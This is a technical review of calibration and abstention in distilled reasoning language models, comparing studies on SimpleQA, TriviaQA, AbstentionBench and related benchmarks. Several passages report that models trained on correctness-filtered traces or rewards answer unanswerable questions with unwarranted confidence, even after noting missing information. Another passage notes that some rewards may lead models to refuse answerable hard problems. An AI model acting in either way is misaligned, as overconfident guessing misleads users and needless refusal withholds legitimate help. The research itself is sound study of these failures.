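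## Stated confidence on factual questions beyond the model's knowledge

Two studies of the same distilled student reach opposite conclusions about its stated confidence on factual questions. Zeng and colleagues found R1-Distill-Qwen-32B more overconfident than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, while Yoon and colleagues found it much better calibrated than the instruct model. The two groups used different questions, treated unanswered questions differently and asked for confidence in different ways.

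Factual questions are a useful test of calibration because reasoning helps little if the model never learned the fact. A well-calibrated model should state low confidence when it has to guess.

### Opposite results for one student

Zeng and colleagues used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions that OpenAI researchers chose to be hard for language models, and FreshQA, a set of 600 questions whose answers often change. Yoon and colleagues took 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NonambigQA, a set of real search queries that each have one clear answer. The table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC for models with 32 billion parameters.

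| Test | Instruct model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 5.3%, 0.623, 0.615 | 7.3%, 0.702, 0.611 |
| FreshQA | 35.2%, 0.438, 0.732 | 36.3%, 0.483, 0.769 |
| NonambigQA | 51.7%, 0.297, 0.720 | 49.1%, 0.195, 0.749 |
| TriviaQA | 71.8%, 0.129, 0.769 | 72.7%, 0.042, 0.782 |

Higher accuracy explained the lower ECE on AIME, but it can't explain the student's lower ECE in Yoon and colleagues' study, because the two models were about equally accurate on all four tests. The student stated less confidence. Accuracy plus ECE, which is the upper limit on average confidence, was 85% for the instruct model and 77% for the student on TriviaQA, and 81% and 69% on NonambigQA. On NonambigQA, the Brier score was 0.303 for the instruct model and 0.241 for the student. A constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would score 0.250, so the instruct model's stated confidence was worse than a constant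 and the student's was slightly better.

The size of the gap on TriviaQA depends on which questions the researchers drew. Over five resampled sets of 1,000 questions, ECE averaged 0.100 for the instruct model and 0.051 for the student, a gap of about 0.05 rather than 0.09. On NonambigQA, the averages were 0.306 for the instruct model and 0.223 for the student.

The studies' AUROC results differ much less. The student ranked its answers slightly better than the instruct model did on three tests and almost identically on SimpleQA. The results therefore conflict almost entirely on how much confidence the student states.

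### The difficulty of the questions

The student answered 73% of the TriviaQA questions correctly but only 7% of the SimpleQA questions. With a difference that large, the same model can have a low ECE on one dataset and a high ECE on another. The stated-confidence results of Xi and colleagues, split by dataset, show this in two reasoning models. They used the same prompt for all four sets, and their version of SimpleQA is a cleaned selection of 1,000 questions.

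| Questions | Qwen3-14B: accuracy, ECE, AUROC | Ministral-3-8B: accuracy, ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9%, 0.178, 0.825 | 66.4%, 0.247, 0.669 |
| NQ-open | 44.0%, 0.436, 0.705 | 37.0%, 0.513, 0.643 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7%, 0.529, 0.812 | 20.7%, 0.627, 0.734 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6%, 0.661, 0.627 | 6.1%, 0.761, 0.531 |

Qwen3-14B's average stated confidence was about 91% on TriviaQA and 73% on the harder SimpleQA, a drop of 18 points, while its accuracy fell by 66 points. The model would seem moderately overconfident if tested only on TriviaQA, but its stated confidence would seem nearly useless if tested only on SimpleQA.

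Missing confidence scores don't explain why ECE is higher on SimpleQA than on TriviaQA. About 15% of Qwen3-14B's responses on SimpleQA contained no readable score, and the ECE in the table excludes them. When Xi and colleagues counted every missing score as a confidence of zero, ECE on SimpleQA fell to 0.545, still three times the corresponding figure for TriviaQA (0.182).

The confidence values a model is willing to state limit what each kind of test can show. Yoon and colleagues observed that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rarely stated less than 55% on TriviaQA. If a model never states less than f and its accuracy a is below f, then

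$$\text{ECE}\ \ge\ \overline{\text{conf}}-a\ \ge\ f-a$$

With f = 0.55, a model that is right on 73% of questions can still be perfectly calibrated, for example if it states 95% on 45% of the questions and 55% on the rest, and is right at those rates. On SimpleQA, the student was right 7% of the time, so its ECE would be at least 0.48 even if it stated 55% for every answer. On NonambigQA, the lower limit is only 0.06.

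A test like TriviaQA can show whether the model distinguishes answers that should get 55% confidence from those that should get 95%, but the model makes too few wild guesses on it to show whether it would give them 10%. On SimpleQA, nearly every answer should get low confidence, so a model that avoids low values gets a high ECE even if it uses high values well, though AUROC is still informative.

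Difficulty also affects models that were never trained on reasoning traces. Tao compared 80 models and found that uncertainty estimates were better on reasoning tasks than on questions that mainly test knowledge.

But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the order of the two models reversed. Both models had low accuracy on SimpleQA, and the limit applies to any model that rarely states low confidence. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rarely did so either, and used the levels centred on 85% and 95% for more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers. FreshQA and NonambigQA are much closer in difficulty than SimpleQA and TriviaQA, with accuracies of 36% and 49% for the student, yet the student had the higher ECE on only one of them.

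### Questions that the instruct model declined

Zeng and colleagues used a language model to label each response correct, incorrect or "not attempted", which covers replies such as "I don't know". They computed ECE only on attempted questions. The students and the models trained with reinforcement learning attempted almost every question. The table counts the "not attempted" responses across SimpleQA and FreshQA, which together have about 4,900 questions.

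| Model size | Instruct | Distilled student | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 (DeepCoder) |
| 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 (Skywork) |
| 671B | 480 (DeepSeek-V3) | none tested | 81 (DeepSeek-R1) |

The 32-billion-parameter instruct model declined to answer about half of the questions, presumably those it knew least about, and its ECE excludes them. Its 5.3% accuracy on SimpleQA appears to count declined questions as wrong. If so, it got 10% to 13% of the SimpleQA questions it attempted right, compared with about 7% for the student. The published ECEs therefore compare the student's answers to nearly all the questions with the instruct model's answers to an easier half.

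Zeng and colleagues also separately scored the questions that both models attempted and those that only the reasoning model attempted. The table combines SimpleQA and FreshQA, and its last column is accuracy plus ECE.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attempted | Instruct 14B | 12.5% | 0.598 | 72% |
| Both attempted | Student 14B | 10.5% | 0.692 | 80% |
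| Only the student attempted | Student 14B | 2.4% | 0.718 | 74% |
| Both attempted | Instruct 32B | 17.4% | 0.591 | 77% |
| Both attempted | Student 32B | 17.5% | 0.640 | 82% |
| Only the student attempted | Student 32B | 3.7% | 0.717 | 75% |
| Both attempted | DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 0.496 | 77% |
| Both attempted | DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6% | 0.317 | 66% |
| Only R1 attempted | DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4% | 0.371 | 49% |

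On the questions that both 32-billion-parameter models attempted, accuracy was equal, but the student's ECE was 0.049 higher because its stated confidence was about 5 points higher. Across all the questions each model attempted, the ECE gap was about 0.09. Differences in which questions the models attempted therefore account for a little under half of the gap at this size. At 14 billion parameters, they account for almost none of it, since the gap on shared questions was already 0.094.

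The 32-billion-parameter student answered roughly 2,400 questions that the instruct model had declined. It got about 90 right and more than 2,300 wrong, with an average stated confidence of about 75%. The prompt asked for a "best guess", which the student gave and the instruct model did not. But the prompt also asked for a confidence from 0% to 100%, so the student could have guessed and still stated a low confidence, such as 5%.

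Zeng and colleagues tested two further students that began as instruct models. OpenThinker2-32B left 43 questions unattempted, and R1-Distill-Llama-70B left 78, compared with 1,107 for the instruct model of the same size. Training on traces seems to have removed most of the tendency to decline that these two had already learned, so the fall in declined questions doesn't come from starting with a base checkpoint that never learned to decline.

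OpenAI's reasoning models changed in the opposite direction on SimpleQA. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reproduces results showing that o1-preview declined 9.2% of questions, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and o1-mini declined 28.5%, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o-mini. Training a model to reason at length therefore doesn't necessarily make it answer every question. The paper also points out that graders assign the label "not attempted" to free-text replies. They could label a reply that hedges and then offers a name either way, so counts from different graders may not be comparable.

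More reasoning can still make a given model more likely to commit to an answer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that higher reasoning effort made the model give wrong answers more often, and that reinforcement learning on knowledge-calibration tasks seemed to reduce the effect. This might explain part of the students' behaviour, since they write much longer traces than the instruct models, but nobody has tested the students at different trace lengths on SimpleQA.

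Questions that the models declined to answer affect the results much less in Yoon and colleagues' study, because the researchers reran the model whenever a response lacked an answer or a confidence in the required format. Both models were therefore scored on essentially the same 1,000 questions per test, and neither could lower its ECE by skipping the questions that were hardest for it.

### How the researchers asked for confidence

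Zeng and colleagues asked for confidence as a percentage. Yoon and colleagues asked for a named level of confidence and also repeated their factual tests with two other formats. Each table cell gives the instruct model's ECE, then the student's.

| Format | TriviaQA | NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Named levels with probability ranges | 0.129, 0.042 | 0.297, 0.195 |
| Named levels only | 0.099, 0.059 | 0.259, 0.219 |
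| A probability written directly | 0.195, 0.184 | 0.374, 0.380 |

When the models wrote a probability directly, as in Zeng and colleagues' study, the student's advantage nearly vanished on TriviaQA and became a tiny disadvantage on NonambigQA. The student's average confidence rose from at most 77% to about 90% on TriviaQA, and from at most 69% to about 86% on NonambigQA, while its accuracy changed by less than 2 points. The change in format thus raised its stated confidence by 14 to 17 points, about three times the 5-point difference between that study's two 32-billion-parameter models on the questions both attempted.

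The student's AUROC advantage grew when the format changed to a directly written probability. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 0.806 for the student and 0.735 for the instruct model. On NonambigQA, it was 0.770 for the student and 0.672 for the instruct model.

Reasoning models in other families also lost their advantage on NonambigQA with this format. GLM-Z1 had a higher ECE than GLM-4 (0.306 against 0.217), and Qwen3 had almost the same ECE with thinking as without (0.380 and 0.379). EXAONE-Deep kept a small lead over EXAONE-3.5 (0.330 against 0.357). Yoon and colleagues say reasoning models still generally do better with a directly written probability. That holds for AUROC, where they led in all eight comparisons, but not for ECE on NonambigQA, the harder of the two tests.

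Yoon and colleagues added a forced assessment of confidence to the student's traces, but it seems to matter much less than the format. When they removed it, the student's ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.063 on TriviaQA and fell from 0.195 to 0.187 on NonambigQA, while AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.03. Yoon and colleagues also gave the instruct model extra help, such as a separate turn for assessing its confidence or a request to report confidence after each of four steps. Its best ECEs were 0.107 on TriviaQA and 0.278 on NonambigQA, still well above the student's.

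With Zeng and colleagues' two-turn prompt, by contrast, the student's ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.702 to 0.725, while the instruct model's fell from 0.623 to 0.506. On FreshQA, both models' ECE fell by about 0.05, so the gap between them hardly changed.

Together, these results remove most of the conflict between the two studies. In Yoon and colleagues' data, the two models are about equally overconfident when they write their confidence directly as a number and answer every question. In Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the instruct model can skip the questions it knows least about, which lowers its ECE further. A few points of extra confidence on the shared questions remain unexplained, and could come from the choice of questions or from other differences between the prompts, such as the 80% example in Zeng and colleagues' prompt.

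The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that distillation makes models more or less overconfident about facts. It does support the narrower claim that the 32-billion-parameter student can express less confidence than the instruct model when it chooses among named levels. Neither study tried the named levels on SimpleQA, so we don't know whether this holds for questions that hard. Running both models on all of SimpleQA with each format, and requiring an answer every time, would resolve most of the remaining uncertainty.

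### The students and their teacher

DeepSeek-R1 was clearly better calibrated than its student models on factual questions in Zeng and colleagues' main test. Yoon and colleagues did not test DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy, ECE and AUROC.

| Model | SimpleQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.7%, 0.719, 0.613 | 32.2%, 0.523, 0.754 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7.3%, 0.702, 0.611 | 36.3%, 0.483, 0.769 |
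| Skywork-32B | 6.8%, 0.624, 0.615 | 36.2%, 0.442, 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.4%, 0.515, 0.695 | 52.4%, 0.356, 0.740 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.7%, 0.324, 0.705 | 53.5%, 0.299, 0.767 |

R1 answered four times as many SimpleQA questions correctly as its 32-billion-parameter student, yet its average confidence was about 62%, compared with 78% for the student. R1's lower ECE therefore reflects both its greater knowledge and its lower confidence.

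The teacher, R1, also lowered its confidence more when questions got harder. On questions that DeepSeek-V3 had declined, R1's average confidence was at most 49%, down from about 66% on the questions that both models attempted. R1 must therefore have stated values well below 55% for many of these answers. The 32-billion-parameter student's confidence fell only from 82% to 75% on the questions that its instruct counterpart, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had declined. The comparison is rough because the two sets of declined questions differ, but the student did worse on its set (under 4% correct) than R1 did on its own (11%).

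R1's good result on SimpleQA also depends on the prompt. With the two-turn prompt, its ECE rose from 0.324 to 0.551, above V3's 0.500. If R1 still answered about 30% of the questions correctly, its average confidence rose to about 85%. This SimpleQA result is an exception to Zeng and colleagues' own claim that large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 showed consistently improved calibration on these tests. On FreshQA, R1 remained slightly better calibrated than V3 with the two-turn prompt (ECE of 0.324 against 0.338).

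Further reinforcement learning brought one student's ECE back to the level of the instruct model. The resulting model, Skywork, had an ECE of 0.624 on SimpleQA and 0.442 on FreshQA, within 0.005 of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's on both. It was no more accurate than the student and declined even fewer questions, so the improvement came from lower stated confidence. Zeng and colleagues describe a U-shaped path, in which calibration gets worse with distillation and partly recovers with reinforcement learning, but there was almost no recovery at 14 billion parameters. DeepCoder's ECE was only about 0.01 lower than the 14-billion-parameter student's on each test.

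Xi and colleagues fine-tuned the Qwen3-14B base checkpoint on 10,000 TriviaQA traces, including their stated confidence, written by the finished Qwen3-14B, a teacher of the same size. The student's ECE was 0.159 on TriviaQA and averaged 0.522 over the three harder sets, compared with 0.178 and 0.542 for the teacher. The student reproduced nearly all of the teacher's overconfidence, including on kinds of questions missing from its training data. The researchers selected traces whose wording matched the stated confidence, not those with right answers, so this result concerns imitation rather than the effect of a correctness filter.

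### Newer distilled models

No 2026 study has yet repeated the SimpleQA comparison on a newer distilled model and its instruct counterpart. The closest evidence comes from *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026), which tested DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on traces from the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers had a language model rate how decisively each reasoning step was worded, from 0 to 1, and averaged the ratings over the trace, rather than asking the tested model for a number.

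The student solved 6.3% of the questions in HLE (*Humanity's Last Exam*), a set of expert questions from many fields, and its wording had an average decisiveness of 0.68. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, it solved 63.9% with a decisiveness of 0.67. A reader could not have told from the tone of the traces that the student was ten times as likely to be right on MuSR. QwQ-32B, a larger model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, had the same problem. It solved 11.2% of HLE with a decisiveness of 0.55, and 65.3% of MuSR with a decisiveness of 0.54.

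In these figures, as in the SimpleQA results, expressed certainty is only weakly linked to difficulty, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. HLE tests reasoning as well as knowledge, and decisive wording in the middle of a trace is not a claim about the final answer. Gani and colleagues conclude that distillation changes a model's internal confidence but not necessarily how decisively it writes.

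On easier factual questions, the type of training may matter little. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) averaged results over groups of instruct and reasoning models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science exam questions, and found only minor differences between the groups. The paper suggests that short factual questions need too little step-by-step reasoning for the groups to differ much. Averaging can also hide opposite changes, such as confidence rising in one model family and falling in another.

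## Unanswerable questions and the loss of "I don't know"

Training on reasoning traces makes language models less likely to decline questions that have no answer. In the two cleanest comparisons, the share of such questions that a model declined fell from 66% to 46% and from 71% to 43%. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers can have a similar effect.

### Questions that nobody can answer

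A model can guess the answer to a SimpleQA question even if it never learned it, but an unanswerable question has no right answer to guess. The question may leave out information needed to answer it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg, but doesn't give the dog's weight. A question may also rest on a false premise, such as when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*, or concern something nobody knows yet, such as who will host the 2050 Olympics.

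Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, offer a formal definition. Let F(c, q) be the set of answers that the context c supports for the question q. The question is answerable if

$$|\mathcal{F}(c,q)|=1$$

The dog question fails this test because every possible weight gives a different dose. A problem with contradictory conditions also fails, because nothing can satisfy all of them.

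A model with a 7% chance of answering a SimpleQA question correctly should state 7% confidence. On an unanswerable question, any definite answer is wrong, so the only calibrated confidence is zero. ECE on a set of such questions equals the model's average confidence, and AUROC is undefined because there are no right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

### How accuracy filtering removes abstention

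Because "I don't know" never matches a known answer, a correctness filter discards refusals along with errors. If a model answers a group of hard questions correctly in 30% of samples, answers wrongly in 50% and declines in 20%, the filter keeps only the correct 30%.

A scoring rule makes the incentive explicit. Give a right answer 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, so declining is better when

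$$p<\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and a refusal scores zero. With c = 1, a model should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. A correctness filter discards wrong answers and refusals alike, which corresponds to c = 0, so the threshold falls to zero. A guess with a 1% chance of being right occasionally enters the training data, but a refusal never does.

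Unanswerable questions are also missing from the training data, because they have no known answer to check against. To handle them, the student must generalize from questions in which nothing was missing. If a training trace contains a remark that a value seems to be missing, the value usually turns up later or proves unnecessary, since the trace ends in the right answer.

Removing the filter might not bring back many refusals. DeepSeek-R1 rarely declined to answer even the factual questions that Zeng and colleagues gave it, so its unfiltered traces on solvable mathematics problems would probably contain few refusals too.

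### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to catch models that decline too readily. The benchmark covers missing context, false premises, unknown answers, unclear requests, subjective questions and stale questions, whose answers have changed since the model was trained. The researchers made three of the datasets by taking questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics part of MMLU and deleting everything before the final question.

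A language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judges whether each response is an abstention, broadly defined to include "I don't know", a request for clarification, a correction of a false premise, and an answer with sufficient caveats. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of responses in a test, but those responses came from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, not from reasoning models. The judge's prompt also states whether the question calls for abstention, which could bias it towards the expected verdict. Such a bias would probably affect all models, so it matters less when comparing them.

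The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. Most models had precision close to 1 on most datasets, so they rarely declined questions they should have answered. The table gives averages over the datasets.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
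| Llama-3.1-70B (base) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| s1.1-32B | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| o1 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1 each started from the instruct model in the row above, so each pair differs only in the later training on traces. Recall fell by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other, or 30% and 39% of the starting models' recall. Kirichenko and colleagues report the average drop as 24%, but it is 24 percentage points.

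The 70-billion-parameter student ended up abstaining about as often as Llama-3.1-70B, a base checkpoint from the same family. Training on traces appears to have removed about as much abstention as instruction tuning had added.

Abstention also declined in mathematics, the main subject of the DeepSeek traces. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct correctly answered over 97% of the answerable questions in both GSM8K-Abstain and UMWP, a set of math word problems. The student was slightly less accurate on these questions and abstained much less often on the unanswerable ones.

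The test procedure may exaggerate the loss. Kirichenko and colleagues gave reasoning models 4,000 tokens for the trace and then forced a final answer. For s1.1 they also inserted the words "Final Answer:", which may discourage refusals. But the DeepSeek student's traces on GSM8K-Abstain and UMWP usually ended well before the limit, and its recall fell on those benchmarks too, so truncation can't be the whole explanation.

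Only the DeepSeek student provides clear evidence about filtered traces. DeepSeek-R1 also generated the traces for s1.1, according to the acknowledgements in *s1* (2025), but *AbstentionBench* doesn't state whether anyone checked the answers in those traces. Neither comparison can separate the effects of filtering from those of imitating DeepSeek-R1.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers bias reasoning models towards definite replies. The DeepSeek student models must have acquired any such bias through the teacher's traces.

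### Larger reasoning budgets

When Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, the model became more accurate but no better at abstaining. Its abstention recall stayed about level on GSM8K-Abstain and fell on UMWP. The DeepSeek student's recall generally fell with longer traces on the graduate science and MMLU mathematics questions.

OpenAI's o1 showed no steady trend as reasoning effort increased. On the science questions, its recall was 0.63 at low effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. On GSM8K-Abstain, it stayed at 0.95 or 0.96 at all three settings. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the effort setting changes, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

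### Doubt in the trace, certainty in the answer

Reasoning models often mention in their traces that information is missing and then answer anyway. One question in *AbstentionBench* asks how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down when it is 3 metres above the ground, but the context needed to work this out has been deleted. In its trace, s1.1 notes several times that the ladder's length is missing, tries lengths of 5 and 6 metres, and works backwards from the answer options. It then gives 6√2 metres per second as its final answer, without a caveat.

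When Kirichenko and colleagues showed the judge the traces as well as the final answers, it counted more abstentions on unanswerable questions. But precision fell, particularly for s1.1, because the models also express doubt in their traces about questions that do have answers.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined what models do when they fail to abstain. It tested three DeepSeek students (Llama 8B, Qwen 7B and Qwen 14B), Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on SUM, a set of competition mathematics problems altered to make them unanswerable. The prompt told the models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. Each response was limited to 10,000 tokens. The table gives the results for three models on SUM's 284 unanswerable test problems.

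| Model | Abstained | Gave an unsupported answer | Reached no conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% |

R1-Distill-Qwen-14B abstained on 37.0% of the problems and Qwen3-14B on 54.2%. The two smaller students most often reached no conclusion, typically returning to the same gap in the problem until they ran out of tokens. Liu and colleagues call this cognitive fixation. Forcing an answer at the token limit, as *AbstentionBench* does, would turn some of these unfinished traces into unsupported answers.

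To test whether the models had detected that the questions were unanswerable, Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed traces at successive points and asked for an answer. More than half of the unfinished traces produced "I don't know" at least once, though a trace interrupted many times has many chances to do so. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the correct reason, but asking this reveals that something is wrong with the question.

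The models' internal activations provide evidence that doesn't depend on a leading question. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. By the end of the trace, most of the probes classified over 80% of the test problems correctly, so the activations contain usable information about whether a problem can be solved. However, because the activations come from tokens in the trace, the probes may partly be detecting passages where the model has already written that something is missing.

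Liu and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a reminder that the question might lack information and an instruction to stop if it did. Abstention on SUM rose from 16.9% to 60.9% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama student and from 21.1% to 73.9% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. Accuracy on answerable problems fell by 1 to 2.5 points. Training on traces had therefore not removed the students' ability to abstain.

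Gu and colleagues measured how often a model abstains when it notices that a question lacks necessary information. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-14B with GRPO on problems with missing premises, which raised its abstention rate on underspecified questions from 18.6% to 52.7%. A judge found that the trained model had recognized the missing information in 64.7% of cases. Even after this training, the model therefore answered at least 12% of the questions despite noticing that information was missing.

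Liu and colleagues did not test the checkpoints that their students started from, so their results can't show that training on traces caused the failures. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six reasoning models with instruct counterparts, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across the pairs, the reasoning models were much worse at abstaining than at answering, while the instruct models were better at abstaining. The reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their traces.

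Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning fine-tuning. For the DeepSeek pair, part of the difference could arise because the student was never instruction-tuned.

### Refusal after reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* that reinforcement learning also reduces abstention, so the loss does not come only from supervised training on filtered traces. They use "RFT" for reinforcement fine-tuning, not for rejection sampling. They trained four Qwen and Llama models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0, so the reward made the same distinction as a correctness filter.

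Refusal rates fell for all four models, even though the prompt told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in UMWP before training and 8% afterwards. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined almost none after training.

The effect was much smaller in the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with checkable rewards lowered average recall from 0.67 to 0.66 at 70 billion parameters and from 0.53 to 0.51 at 8 billion. Supervised instruction tuning had already caused a sharp drop on questions with missing context, which the researchers suspect were rare in the training data.

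These results suggest that models abstain less when their training includes few or no questions that call for abstention and does not reward declining to answer. Filtering traces on answerable questions for correctness creates both conditions, but rewarding correct answers can too. Nobody appears to have trained the same model on filtered and unfiltered traces and compared abstention, so it is unknown how much the filter itself contributes.

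### Adding unanswerable questions to the training data

Shi and colleagues repeated their training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones from SUM, and rewarded the model on these only when it refused to answer. The table gives refusal rates on unanswerable questions and accuracy on GSM8K, first without the replacement and then with it. SelfAware contains factual questions that have no known answer.

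| Model | UMWP refusals | SelfAware refusals | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1%, 81% | 1%, 94% | 90%, 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 9%, 99% | 90%, 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 1%, 70% | 83%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0%, 4% | 16%, 35% | 80%, 80% |

Training on unanswerable mathematics problems also taught three of the models to decline unanswerable factual questions. Shi and colleagues see this as evidence that the models had learned to recognize the limits of their knowledge. But all of their answerable test sets were mathematical, so the experiment can't rule out that a model declining 99% of unanswerable factual questions would also decline many answerable ones. The smallest model declined most unanswerable problems only once they made up 30% of its training data.

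The new reward also changes when declining pays. Let u be the probability that a question is unanswerable, given what the model can tell about it, and let p be the chance that the model is right if an answer exists. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average and declining earns u, so declining is better when

$$u>\frac{p}{1+p}$$

The threshold is 0.47 for an easy problem with p = 0.9 but only 0.09 for a hard one with p = 0.1, so even a slight suspicion that a hard problem has no answer can make refusing the better choice. This reward may therefore teach a model to decline hard problems that do have answers.

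Supervised traces can include refusals too. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used DeepSeek-V3 to write traces for a roughly equal mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. For the unanswerable ones, the final response had to decline first, then identify or ask for the missing information. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned models on traces that first state whether the question is answerable and, if it isn't, go straight to an abstention. Both projects then applied reinforcement learning, so the final models' results don't isolate the effect of the supervised traces.

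A correctness filter can keep abstentions if the data label some questions as unanswerable. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the correct response is to abstain when the passage doesn't contain the answer. It kept questions that a strong teacher answered correctly at least once in eight attempts and a weak teacher never answered correctly. Unanswerable questions made up 26.5% of the training set for a Qwen3 student and 49.9% for a Llama student. The students then abstained on 71.6% and 73.0% of the unanswerable test questions. The strongest competing distillation methods came within 3 points of these figures.

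When a premise is missing, a model can sometimes give a more useful response than a plain refusal. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) uses 120,000 problems with missing premises and a reward that also favours asking for the missing value or giving an answer that depends on it. For the dog owner, "5 mg for each kilogram she weighs" would be a better reply than "I don't know".

### Abstention and calibration

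A model can be well calibrated without ever abstaining. Suppose a test has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions. Model A answers all of them. It assigns 80% confidence to its answers on the answerable questions, gets 40 of those right, and assigns 5% to its answers on the unanswerable ones, so its ECE is 0.025. Model B declines every unanswerable question, assigns 99% to its answers on the rest, and also gets 40 right. Its abstention is perfect, but its ECE on the questions it answered is 0.19.

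A user could make model A abstain by discarding every answer below 50% confidence. Model B's stated confidence can't identify its ten mistakes, because it is the same for every answer. Abstention also depends on the penalty for an error, as the scoring rule with c showed. Two models with identical, perfectly calibrated confidence would decline different numbers of questions if only one had learned to treat errors as serious.

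The fall in abstention recall therefore doesn't establish that the students became more overconfident. *AbstentionBench* didn't collect confidence values, and its broad definition of abstention could include an answer given with low stated confidence. Liu and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities when an interrupted model wrote "I don't know". It was lower in traces that went on to fail than in those that ended in abstention. However, it reflects how strongly the model favoured a refusal, not how confident it was in the answer it eventually gave.

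The closest evidence on stated confidence comes from answerable questions. On the SimpleQA and FreshQA questions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct declined, the DeepSeek student of the same size neither declined nor gave a low confidence score.

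## Agreement between sampled answers when outputs become less varied

Fine-tuning on correct traces can make a model's sampled answers to a question more alike. This raises agreement whether the common answer is right or wrong, and calibration improves only if accuracy rises enough to match. Studies of repeated self-training have found that solutions become more uniform, but it is much less clear whether final answers do too, and whether agreement then overstates accuracy.

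### Estimating agreement from a limited number of samples

As a confidence score, agreement is the most common answer's share of N samples. If an answer would get a share q of unlimited samples, the standard error of its share among N is

$$\text{SE}(\hat q)=\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{N}}$$

With q = 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 for ten samples and 0.06 for 64. The formula applies to an answer chosen in advance. The leading answer leads partly by luck, so its share in a small sample tends to be too high. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the leading one gets 62% of ten votes on average. A researcher can remove this bias by using half of the samples to find the leading answer and the other half to estimate its share.

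In a small sample, the leading answer may also not be the one the model gives most often. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a threshold for the gap between the top two answers' vote shares. If the gap exceeds 1.16/√N, they consider it very likely that the leading answer would still lead with unlimited samples. For ten samples the threshold is 0.37, so a vote of seven to three passes with a gap of 0.4. But the derivation treats the two vote counts as independent, although the answers compete for the same N votes. With only two answers, the standard error of the gap is 1/√N rather than the 0.71/√N implied by independence, which raises the threshold to 0.52. A model equally likely to give either answer would give a particular one at least seven of ten votes 17% of the time.

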